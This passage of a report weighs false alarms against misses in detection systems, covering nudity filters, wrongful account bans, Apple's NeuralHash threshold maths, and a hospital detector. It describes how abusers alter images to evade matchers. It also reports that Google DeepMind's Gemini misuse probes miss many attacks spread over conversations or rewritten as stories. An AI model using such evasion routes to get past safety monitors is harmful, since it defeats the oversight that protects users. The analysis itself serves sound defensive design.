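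Using a PIN or badge is quicker than asking a supervisor, but colleagues can share them. If the clock accepts a PIN whenever the camera fails, an employee can look away from the camera and type in an absent colleague's number. The clock could deter this by taking a photo each time someone uses a PIN, so that a supervisor can check a sample of the photos.

At the door to a dangerous area, using a PIN alone as the fallback would defeat the face check, because an intruder who knew the PIN could fail the check on purpose. The fallback there should be a guard who knows the staff, or a second person with access who can vouch for the employee. Each false rejection then takes up another person's time, so a good camera and good lighting matter more at the door than at the attendance clock.

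## Nudity filters: blurring, removing and reporting a picture

Like a face recognition camera, a nudity filter can do a little harm or a lot, depending on what it controls. The same score from the same model might lead a phone to blur a picture, a social network to remove a post or close an account, or a company to report a customer to the police. Different people suffer in each case:

| What follows a flag | Harm from a miss | Harm from a false alarm |
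|---|---|---|
| Blur and warn | A child sees or sends a nude picture without warning | The user taps through a warning or asks a parent |
| Remove the post | Viewers see it, and anyone pictured without consent stays exposed | The author loses the post and readers lose the information |
| Close the account | An abuser can keep contacting children | The owner loses messages, photos and perhaps a business |
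| Report to the police | A child may stay with an abuser | The police investigate an innocent person |

### Classifiers and matchers

Companies use two kinds of software to find pictures containing nudity. A classifier is trained on labelled examples and assesses each new picture by its appearance. A matcher compares each new picture with a list of known ones.

A classifier can recognise nudity in a picture that nobody has reported before, but it can also mistake harmless things for nudity. SafeToNet's HarmBlock is a classifier that blocks explicit pictures on children's phones. The company's *How HarmBlock Works* says that it sometimes misclassified pigs, hairless animals and skin-like textures during development. A classifier can also correctly identify what a picture shows but misjudge whether the rules forbid it, because the picture may not show why somebody took it.

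A matcher turns each picture into a short code, called a perceptual hash, which stays almost the same if somebody resizes or crops the picture. It compares this code with a list of codes from known images. Many companies have used Microsoft's matcher, PhotoDNA, since 2009 to find known images of child abuse. A matcher misses every picture that isn't on its list, and some altered copies of those that are. It raises a false alarm if an unrelated picture has a similar code, or if the list includes a picture that shouldn't be there.

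Apple (2021) compared 100 million innocent photos with a list of known child-abuse images and found only three false matches. SafeToNet reports that HarmBlock wrongly flags 0.54% of harmless pictures, a rate 180,000 times as high, but the two programs do different jobs, so this is only a rough comparison. Matching photos against a list can't find a child whose abuse nobody has reported yet, so Google built a classifier for abuse images in 2018.

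### Warnings on a child's device

Apple's Communication Safety feature blurs pictures that seem to show nudity when a child receives them or tries to send them, and displays a warning. It is on by default for under-18s. Teenagers can view the picture anyway, but a child under 13 needs a parent to enter a passcode if the parents have set one. The classifier runs on the device, and Apple doesn't learn what it finds.

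A false alarm does little harm here, because a teenager who taps through the warnings sees a harmless picture. Apple made the same argument about attacks in 2021, saying that someone who sends a child a harmless picture altered to look explicit to the classifier causes only a needless warning. The argument doesn't cover explicit pictures that the classifier misses, which reach the child without a warning, just as they would if the feature didn't exist.

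With Apple's latest software, a child who receives a nude picture in a message or video call can also report the sender. Apple reviews the picture only if the child asks it to, and may then inform the police.

Apple's guide to the feature gives no error rates. SafeToNet reports that HarmBlock catches 92.78% of the harmful pictures in its own test collection and wrongly flags 0.54% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 97.78%, which implies that about a quarter of the test pictures were harmful, a far higher share than a child's phone would normally show.

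Suppose a child sees 2,000 pictures a day and two are explicit. At SafeToNet's rates, the filter would block about 11 harmless pictures a day and let through about one explicit picture a week. Only 15% of the pictures it blocked would be explicit. The filter would still be worth using if seeing an explicit picture did more than about six times as much harm as a needless block, and most parents would probably agree that it does. HarmBlock also acts only after several video frames give the same result, so there may be fewer interruptions in practice.

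SafeToNet chose to make the filter cautious. Its *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content* warns that the filter may block pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The company also tested the filter on real abuse images with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet. At the most protective setting, the filter flagged every abuse image in the sample as harmful, with no observed increase in false alarms on neutral pictures. SafeToNet doesn't give the size of either sample, so it is hard to judge how reliable these results are.

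*How accurate is HarmBlock AI?*, by the phone maker HMD, gives an accuracy of "up to 95%" in user testing. A single accuracy figure is of little use for judging a filter like this, because if 1 picture in 1,000 is explicit, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.9% accurate.

Other classifiers seem to miss much more. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a nudity detector that researchers use to test image generators. The detector missed 21% of one collection of real pictures and 25% of another, even though the pictures were selected because the nudity was obvious.

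### From blurring to blocking

The UK government wants phones to block nude pictures instead of blurring them. Its action plan on violence against women and girls came out in December 2025, and on 8 June 2026 the government gave Apple and Google three months to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, it threatened fines, raised the possibility of criminal liability for executives, and complained that Apple's detection didn't cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps.

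Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible for digital policy, told Parliament on 8 September that the changes the companies had offered were not enough (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). She promised a law that, according to the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, would require the filter to be on by default and to cover the camera and every app. Adults could turn it off only by proving their age. The government may reconsider if the companies solve the problem first.

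The case for including the camera is strong. The government cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) that 91% of the child-abuse reports the IWF recorded in 2024 contained pictures that children had made themselves, often because somebody had groomed or blackmailed them. No matcher could stop a child from taking such a picture, because a new picture isn't on any list yet. The IWF's *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'* (2026) argues that blocking would prevent new abuse images from being made.

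A false alarm does more harm when the filter blocks a picture than when it blurs one. A 16-year-old can tap through a needless blur, but under the UK government's plan nobody under 18 could override a block. Blocking could also do harm in some cases where the flag is correct, for example by preventing a teenager from photographing a rash for a doctor. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, reported that child-safety groups support the plan and privacy experts worry about phones scanning their owners' pictures.

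The government says it must be "impossible" for children to take, view or send nude images. Taken literally, this requires a miss rate of zero, but HarmBlock misses about 7% of harmful pictures in its maker's test. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also block more pictures of swimwear. The government's announcements set no limit on false alarms, whereas the American braking standard tests for two kinds.

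### The breast-cancer post

When a social network removes a post, the author can't override the decision with a tap. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted an image made up of eight photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer, five of them with uncovered nipples. A classifier removed the post, although Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), allowed nudity for breast-cancer awareness. The classifier had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese on the image.

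The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had taken the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* and ruled against the original removal. The post belonged to a campaign that ran in October, so restoring it in December could not undo the harm. The harm from a wrongful removal therefore depends partly on how long an appeal takes.

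The Board also found that the errors would mainly affect women, because Facebook's rules forbid images of female nipples but allow male ones. It wanted users to be able to appeal to a person. It also asked Facebook to check a representative sample of automatic removals, which would reveal mistakes that nobody had appealed against, and to publish the share that reviewers reversed.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company removes sexual images by default to stop people sharing pictures of children, or of adults who have not consented. This treats every uncertain picture as though it might be one of these. The Board accepted that automatic removal may be necessary for such pictures because the harm is immediate and irreparable. But it wanted Facebook to remove them under its separate rules on sexual exploitation, without enforcing the adult nudity rule more strictly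 than necessary. A cost matrix therefore needs separate rows for exploitative pictures and consensual adult nudity.

In July 2021, Meta improved how its system reads text on images. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. It doesn't make clear how many of these posts the reviewers kept.

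### Meta's change of 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus its software on illegal content and serious violations. For milder violations, it would rely more on users' reports, which in effect raised the threshold for removing posts nobody had reported. Meta estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that mistakes had since fallen by half, while the amount of forbidden content people saw had hardly changed for most rules. If so, many of the earlier removals had done little good.

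By the middle of 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter, which makes mistakes sound much rarer. Both figures can be true because the second is a share of all content, most of which breaks no rule and stays up. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals.

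These figures cover all of Meta's rules, but they indicate roughly how accurate a nudity filter must be before it removes posts by itself. In the second quarter of 2026, nudity and sexual activity that broke the rules made up 0.07% to 0.08% of what people saw on Facebook. If 0.08% of posts broke the nudity rule, only about 12% of removals by a filter with HarmBlock's error rates would be correct. To raise that to 91% with the same detection rate, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 14,000 acceptable posts, less than one-seventieth of HarmBlock's rate.

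### Closed accounts

After Meta's change, users complained of wrongful bans. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that tens of thousands of people said Meta had closed their accounts by mistake, often after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. CTV News mentioned a 26-year-old Dutch woman who lost an account with more than 5,000 followers that she used for her dress shop.

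The timing doesn't show that the change caused the bans. Meta relaxed its automatic searches for milder violations, but many of these complaints concern the most serious ones, which it was still looking for. A false accusation also does the most harm in these cases. Some people told the BBC they feared the police would come.

Eastern Eye reported in July 2026 that Meta had automatically disabled more than four million accounts in 2025 after detecting signs of suspicious behaviour. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of these bans were mistaken, but if 1% were, 40,000 people lost their accounts unfairly. However, the same article was about abusive advertisements that Meta's checks had missed, so raising the threshold for disabling accounts would not obviously be an improvement.

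Platforms can reduce wrongful bans by waiting for several violations before closing an account. Digital Rights Foundation's *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026) describes an Instagram account that Meta closed in 2025 after repeated violations, including five posts in the final year. If each removal had a 9% chance of being a mistake, and the mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong about 6 times in a million. But mistakes on similar pictures may not be independent, so a cancer charity that posts similar photographs every week could easily have five removed for the same mistaken reason.

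### The father Google reported

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send photos for the doctor to review before a video appointment. The father's phone copied his pictures to Google's servers, where Google's classifier flagged them. Two days later, Google closed his account. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identified him only as Mark.

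Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. He explained the infection in an appeal, which Google rejected within days. Police obtained everything in his account and decided no crime had occurred, but the investigator couldn't reach him because his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but it still refused to restore his account.

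A father in Houston had almost the same experience that week, and the police cleared him too. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* confirms that neither man recovered his account. A mother in Colorado got hers back after four months, once The New York Times asked Google about it.

As a fallback, Google has a human moderator check flagged photos before it reports them. But the moderators saw only the explicit picture of a child that the classifier had flagged, and Google told The New York Times that they hadn't noticed a rash or redness. The police in Houston cleared the second father quickly because he could show them his messages to the paediatrician, which the moderators didn't have.

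Further review can also produce new suspicions. According to EFF, a digital civil-liberties group, Google employees went through all of Mark's family photos. They found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably a private moment he had filmed with his wife and son.

American law requires companies to report apparent child-abuse images, so Google couldn't have waited for an explanation. Asking first might also lead a real abuser to destroy evidence. But Google could legally have reopened the accounts once the police had cleared the men. That would have made these false alarms much less harmful without causing Google to miss any abuse.

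Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child-abuse material in 2021. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, about 2,700 people wrongly lost their accounts. The true share is unknown, and most people would be reluctant to say publicly that they had been accused. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives the reports in the United States, got 29.3 million that year. It had 40 analysts, which works out to about 2,000 reports per analyst per day. Most of the reports were of images the center had seen before. A false report of a new image may do more harm because the analysts give new images priority. They counted both fathers' sons among 4,260 potential new victims.

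### Thirty matches before a review

Apple announced a different design in August 2021. A matcher called NeuralHash would compare photos with a list of known child-abuse images as people uploaded them to iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them. An employee would then look at small copies of the matching pictures and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it.

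Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. Suppose an account holds N innocent photos, and each has a chance f of a false match. The expected number of false matches is λ = Nf. There are about N²/2 pairs of photos, and the chance that both photos in a pair falsely match is f², so the chance of at least two false matches is at most about λ²/2. For t matches, the same reasoning gives

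chance of a wrongful flag ≤ λᵗ/t!

where t! is t × (t − 1) × … × 1. Apple had measured a false match rate of 3 in 100 million but assumed a rate of 1 in a million to be safe. For an account with 100,000 photos, λ is then 0.1:

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 12 million |
| 8 | 1 in 4 trillion |

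Eight matches would therefore be enough for this account. Apple expected to require 30 because it assumed that every account was larger than any that existed. By the same formula, 30 matches meet the target for an account with nearly 5 million photos. If a billion accounts each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a wrongful flag, the chance of even one mistake would be 1 in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that false matches are independent. A parent may take 30 almost identical photos of a child in a few seconds, and if one falsely matches the list, the others may too. The risk is then closer to that of a single false match, unless the system counts near-duplicates only once.

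Open Privacy, a research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million test photos showed, and that the matcher might produce more false matches for some kinds of image than for others. Apple had also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures and found no false matches. If the true rate for such pictures were 6 in a million, six times the rate Apple assumed, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. At that rate, a threshold of 30 matches would still meet the target for an account with almost 800,000 pornographic pictures, so the similarity of photos within an account is probably the more serious problem.

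Human review would also work better here than it did at Google. A photo that matches by chance may show a beach or a dog, which a reviewer can dismiss at once, while a classifier's false alarms tend to look like abuse.

Like VoteAlign's calibration, Apple's method sets a limit on false alarms but none on misses. It would not alert Apple to someone with 29 known abuse images or to someone with thousands of new ones.

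### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple delayed the plan after privacy groups objected, and abandoned it in December 2022. Cult of Mac quotes Apple's explanation at the time: "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data."

Apple (2023) gave fuller reasons in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted the company to revive the plan. It said that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit, and that governments might demand searches for other things, such as political or religious material. Both problems would remain even if the matcher never made a mistake.

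The letter also mentioned parents whom other companies had wrongly accused over pictures of their babies. Those cases are a weaker argument against Apple's plan. The photos in the Google cases were new, so a matcher should not have flagged them, and one set of photos would probably not have produced 30 false matches.

When Apple dropped the plan, it accepted that it would miss more abuse material. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials* contrasts Apple's 267 reports of such material in 2023 with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. The state sued Apple in February 2026. A federal court has since returned the case to a state court, and Apple has filed a notice of appeal.

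Apple's 267 reports are so few that it almost certainly missed many images, but the gap between its count and Meta's doesn't measure how many. Meta runs social networks, where many people can share the same picture and each copy can lead to a report, while iCloud is mainly for storage.

### Evasion and planted matches

People who share abuse images have a strong motive to evade detection. They can alter a known picture until matching software no longer recognises it, or make new pictures that are on no list. A classifier offers some protection against both, but attackers can adapt to it as they do to other detectors. SafeToNet tests HarmBlock on cropped, recoloured and partly covered pictures, and limits access to the model's confidence scores because an attacker could use them to find out which changes get a picture past the filter. HarmBlock's published detection rate doesn't measure how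 well it resists deliberate evasion.

An attacker might also want to cause a false alarm, which could get an innocent person's account closed. For example, the attacker could send someone a harmless picture that the software wrongly flags as abuse. Requiring 30 matches makes this harder, but a determined attacker could send 30 pictures. A human reviewer would be the main protection, provided the pictures looked harmless.

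A government could also try to put a political image on the list. Apple planned to use only entries that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently, and to have its own staff review every match before reporting it.

Analysts in the United States add new abuse images to a list that companies share. If they added a family's medical photo by mistake, matching software at many companies could start to flag it. Mark's wife deleted her copies of the photos because she feared Apple would flag her account too.

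### Whether the stakes are medium

Alkhowaiter and colleagues called attacks on a nudity filter for children a medium risk, but they weighted a false alarm about three times as heavily as a missed attack. A filter that only blurs should weight a missed attack more heavily, because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. Their weighting may be reasonable for removing adult nudity from a site for adults, where a miss may only offend somebody and a wrongful removal could hide medical information. A miss is far worse if the picture shows someone who never agreed to its publication.

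"Medium" also leaves out how large the two harms are. Suppose that, on a child's phone, a miss does 50 units of harm and a needless blur does 1. For a police report, suppose that missing an abuser does 1,000,000 units and a wrongful accusation does 20,000. The ratio of harms is 50 in both cases, so the break-even probability is about 2% in both. Blurring a picture that is 98% likely to be harmless seems acceptable, but few people would want the police to investigate someone on that evidence.

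At a probability of 2%, the best decision about blurring has an expected cost of only about 1 unit, so it isn't worth spending 5 units on a check that would resolve the uncertainty. The best decision about reporting has an expected cost of nearly 20,000 units, so a company should be willing to pay for several checks, including one by somebody who can find out why the person took the picture.

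## How an operator can justify its weights

A company deciding whether to blur a picture or call the police needs to know how much worse one error is than the other. Many of the ratios so far have been based on invented harms. An operator has four main ways to find a ratio it can defend, and none of them works everywhere.

### Four ways to find a cost ratio

An operator can justify its weights by tracing each error to its consequences and valuing them in money or in years of healthy life. NHTSA did this for emergency braking, using the value of a statistical life. The method requires estimates of how often the error leads to each outcome and of the outcome's value. Uncertainties in the estimates multiply, so if three estimates could each be wrong by a factor of 3, the ratio between the weights could be wrong by a factor of 27. Analysts also tend to leave out whatever is hard to value, as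 NHTSA did with needless braking.

An operator can survey the people affected to measure how they weigh the two errors, but the question has to match the decision. A clinic, for example, needs a ratio of false alarms to cancers found, not to lives saved. The survey should ask about outcomes, such as a needless second scan, rather than attacks, because people can judge an outcome without knowing what an adversarial example is. Answers can vary enormously, as they did for breast screening, so the operator should test its policy over a range of ratios instead of using the average.

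An operator can infer the relative weight it gives to misses and false alarms from a threshold already in use. As in decision curve analysis, a threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. If guards already stop anyone who has a 1 in 20 chance of carrying somebody else's badge, they are treating a missed impostor as 19 times as bad as a needless stop. This works only if someone chose the threshold deliberately and the score is a real probability. If a hospital recalls 2% of patients because it has appointments for only 2%, the threshold reflects its capacity rather than a judgement about the two errors. The method also carries any mistakes in the old threshold over into the new system.

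**Capping one error.** The operator limits false alarms and catches as many attacks as it can within the limit, as in Neyman–Pearson calibration. This is the easiest method to use when nobody knows how common attacks are, but the cap still implies a cost ratio. Suppose a slightly lower threshold would raise the false-alarm rate by ΔF and the detection rate by ΔD. With an attack rate of q, the change is worthwhile if

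R > (1 − q)/q × ΔF/ΔD.

If 1 image in 10,000 is attacked, and raising the cap on the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise detection from 95% to 96%, the higher cap would add about 1,000 false alarms for each extra attack detected. An operator that keeps the cap at 0.1% is therefore acting as though a missed attack is less than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and it should check whether it believes that.

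The methods are most useful in pairs. If pricing gives a ratio of 200 but the staff's own threshold implies 19, either the prices are wrong or the staff have been too lenient. The operator should find out which before it buys a detector.

### How carmakers grade hazards

Carmakers often grade errors without assigning them a monetary value. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, they rate each hazard on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

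| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injury | Very rare situations | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | | Over 10% of driving time | |

The three classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result: 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. Higher levels require more thorough design, testing and independent review. At level D, for example, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than 1 per 100 million hours of operation, ten times stricter than at levels B and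 C.

Adding the classes works because successive upper exposure classes differ by a factor of roughly ten, as do the shares of drivers who fail to avoid harm in the first two controllability classes. The addition is therefore like multiplying harm by probability, as in the break-even rule, but with rough estimates of each.

One example, with invented ratings, is emergency braking in a car with an attentive driver. Failing to brake for a pedestrian has severity 3, exposure 2 (the driver rarely needs the help) and controllability 2, which total 7, or level A. Braking hard for no reason on a fast road might have severity 2, exposure 4 and controllability 3 (the driver behind has so little time to react), which total 9, or level C. On these ratings, preventing false alarms requires more rigorous engineering than preventing misses, although the US braking standard has much stricter tests for misses.

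If the car drives itself, it has to brake for every pedestrian, not only those the driver overlooked, which could raise the exposure score to 4. If the person behind the wheel is watching a video, as in Tempe, the controllability score rises to 3. The scores for a miss then total 10, the highest level.

ISO 26262 has a large gap for vision systems because it covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, while a camera model can misread a sign even when it is working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such hazards, and ISO/SAE 21434 deals with deliberate attacks. The exposure scale in ISO 26262 is also a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker can create a rare situation on purpose. The standard gives no cost ratio because it grades each hazard separately, but an operator in another field could still use its three scales to decide which errors deserve a careful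 estimate.

### The weights Google DeepMind published

Companies rarely publish the weights they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The detectors screen text rather than images, but the trade-off is the same. They are probes, small models that use the numbers Gemini computes as it processes a prompt, much as VoteAlign uses CLIP's.

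The researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 5. They gave false alarms a weight of 2 on borderline prompts, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, and 50 on ordinary prompts unrelated to security. They explained that they wanted the probe to flag almost no ordinary prompts, but could accept occasional mistakes on borderline ones. They also cited the rarity of "true negatives", by which they presumably meant attacks.

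It looks as though Google DeepMind considers a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as bad as a missed attack. But the weights multiply error rates, not numbers of errors, and ordinary prompts are far more common than attacks. If a share q of prompts are attacks and the rest are ordinary, the implied cost ratio is

R = 5/50 × (1 − q)/q.

A missed attack counts as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 times as bad if 1 in 100,000 is. The paper doesn't give the attack rate, so readers can't tell which ratio, if any, the researchers had in mind.

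Kramár and colleagues also reported what they had tried before. They began with a weight of 1 for missed attacks and changed it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. The table compares the two settings for the kind of probe they selected:

| Error | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on short borderline prompts | 2.01% | 6.71% |
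| Missed attacks in short prompts | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 69.61% | 42.46% |

An operator can reasonably change its weights after seeing their consequences, provided it admits to the change. The researchers also tried fixed limits on false alarms, but found the results confusing because a detector's score jumped when it crossed a limit. They used different weights again in an early automated search for better probes, with 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 4 for misses.

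The choice of weights affected which detector looked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers asked to classify the same prompts, ranked first with a weight of 5 for misses but eighth with a weight of 1, based on the same answers. This result is hard to check because applying the published formula to all nine of Flash's published error rates gives an overall error of 3.1%, not the 2.04% in the paper. The researchers may have left out some tests or weighted them differently.

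Even so, an operator could follow most of this example. The paper gives the weights, the reasons for them, the rejected alternatives and the error rates on each kind of input. It doesn't give an attack rate or enough detail to reproduce the final scores.

### A hospital with 27 false alarms a year

Suppose a hospital uses software to help read 100,000 scans a year and is considering a detector for altered scans. A radiologist would re-read each flagged scan without seeing the software's result. The detector performs as VoteAlign did in Wan and Yang's main test. Figures marked with an asterisk are invented.

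| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Scans a year | 100,000* |
| False alarms a year | 27 |
| Attacks the detector flags | 99.97% |
| Cost of a re-read | £10* (five minutes* at £120 an hour*) |
| Harm from an attack that nobody catches | £20,000* |
| Flagged attacks that the re-read catches | 80%* |
| Cost of running the detector | £0* |

The 27 false alarms take 135 minutes a year, or two and a quarter hours, and cost £270. For each attack, the hospital has a 99.97% chance of paying £10 for a re-read that prevents an average of £16,000 of harm. The expected saving is

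0.9997 × (0.8 × £20,000 − £10) = £15,985.

The detector is therefore worth using if there are more than 270/15,985 attacks a year, which is about one every 59 years, or one per 5.9 million scans.

This looks like an overwhelming case for the detector, but it depends on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time:

| Change | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 1 every 59 years |
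| 10,000 scans a year, with 2.7 false alarms | 1 every 590 years |
| 100 false alarms a year | 1 every 16 years |
| 13,000 false alarms a year | 8 a year |
| A re-read costs £30 | 1 every 20 years |
| An uncaught attack does £2,000 of harm | 1 every 6 years |
| An uncaught attack does £200,000 of harm | 1 every 590 years |
| The detector flags 3% of attacks | 1 every 1.8 years |
| The re-read catches 20% of flagged attacks | 1 every 15 years |
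| Running the detector costs £10,000 a year | 1 every 1.6 years |

The false-alarm rate is the least certain of the borrowed figures, because Wan and Yang measured it on everyday photographs. The 13,000 false alarms in the table assume that the better sparse-autoencoder detector's rate would also be 13% on medical images. At that rate, the re-reads would take nearly 1,100 hours a year.

The hospital can easily measure the detector's false-alarm rate by running it for a month without acting on its flags. If the detector flagged none of that month's 8,300 or so scans, the hospital could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.036%, or 36 false alarms a year.

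The detection rate is a harder problem because attackers may adapt. The table uses 3%, roughly the rate the best of the older detectors achieved against adaptive attackers in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests. Running costs matter even more, because a modest £10,000 for software and maintenance is 37 times the cost of the false alarms.

If every figure is unfavourable to the hospital, the detector flags 13% of scans but detects only 3% of attacks, each re-read costs £30, re-reads catch 20% of flagged attacks, each attack does £2,000 of harm, and running costs are £10,000. The detector then pays for itself only if attackers alter more than a quarter of all scans, which never happens in practice.

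The hospital's history can settle some of these cases. Ten years without an attack would suggest, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 0.3 a year. The rate could still be one attack every 59 years, so a detector that cost nothing to run might be worthwhile. But a detector that costs £10,000 a year needs 0.64 attacks a year to be worthwhile, so a clean record would be a good reason not to buy it. This assumes the hospital would have noticed an attack, which is doubtful when the attack makes changes that people can't see.

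### Whose values set the threshold

The £20,000 is a value judgement as well as an estimate. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether technical experts should make such judgements.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

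Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide how to act on it. He noted that one hypothesis may inform several decisions. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey need different levels of confidence that the batch is safe, so no single verdict would suit both.

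Jeffrey's division of labour fits much of what this report recommends. A developer supplies a score that works as a probability, and the employer, hospital or platform chooses the threshold. This division fits less well when the system has to act by itself. A car can't give its owner a probability and wait for an answer, so the manufacturer has to choose the threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief means accepting a hypothesis about it.

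Heather Douglas made the objection more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She described pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability. Classifying them as tumours risked a false alarm about dioxin, and classifying them as healthy risked missing a real danger.

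Vision systems involve the same kind of decision. Before training begins, somebody decides whether to label a borderline picture as nude. Wan and Yang built a preference for few false alarms into VoteAlign's training. An operator that sets its own threshold still inherits these choices.

Gregor Betz argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid many value judgements by stating their uncertainty openly. A pathologist, for example, could report borderline slides as borderline. Developers could similarly publish how their labellers disagreed and how the error rates change if the doubtful images are relabelled. This wouldn't remove every value judgement from a detector, but it would let the operator see the ones that matter.

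### Harms to different people

A cost ratio adds up harms to different people, which some philosophers think is wrong in principle. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism, which judges actions by total welfare, ignores the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful treatment for their own later benefit, but a gain to somebody else doesn't compensate them for a loss.

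In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician who is trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argued that we should free him at once, however many people are watching. If we added up the viewers' small annoyances, a large enough audience would outweigh his pain, so adding them up must be the wrong way to decide.

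The objection applies to some of the cases in this report. If a delivery platform's face check spared each of a million customers a penny's worth of worry, the total benefit would be £10,000, twice the hypothetical £5,000 loss to a wrongly suspended courier. That wouldn't by itself justify suspending an innocent courier to reassure customers.

Refusing to add up harms at all would be unworkable, though. Setting any speed limit above walking pace means accepting a few deaths to save many people time. One defence of such trade-offs is that each person gains from the policy and faces only a small risk, so each could accept it beforehand. This defence is plausible for emergency braking, since most people are drivers, passengers and pedestrians at different times. It is weaker for couriers, who carry nearly all the risk of a wrongful suspension while the platform and its customers get most of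 the benefit. It is weaker still where the risk isn't evenly spread, as when a face check repeatedly fails the same few people.

An operator can keep using cost ratios and still respect the objection by limiting what any one person may suffer. An employer could set its face recognition threshold by total cost but also require someone to fix the problem before any employee is turned away more than, say, five times in a year. A platform could give every owner a chance to explain before it closes their account.

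### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the resulting text.

The provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and its instructions must state the accuracy users can expect. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against adversarial examples, which the Act names. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can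 stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

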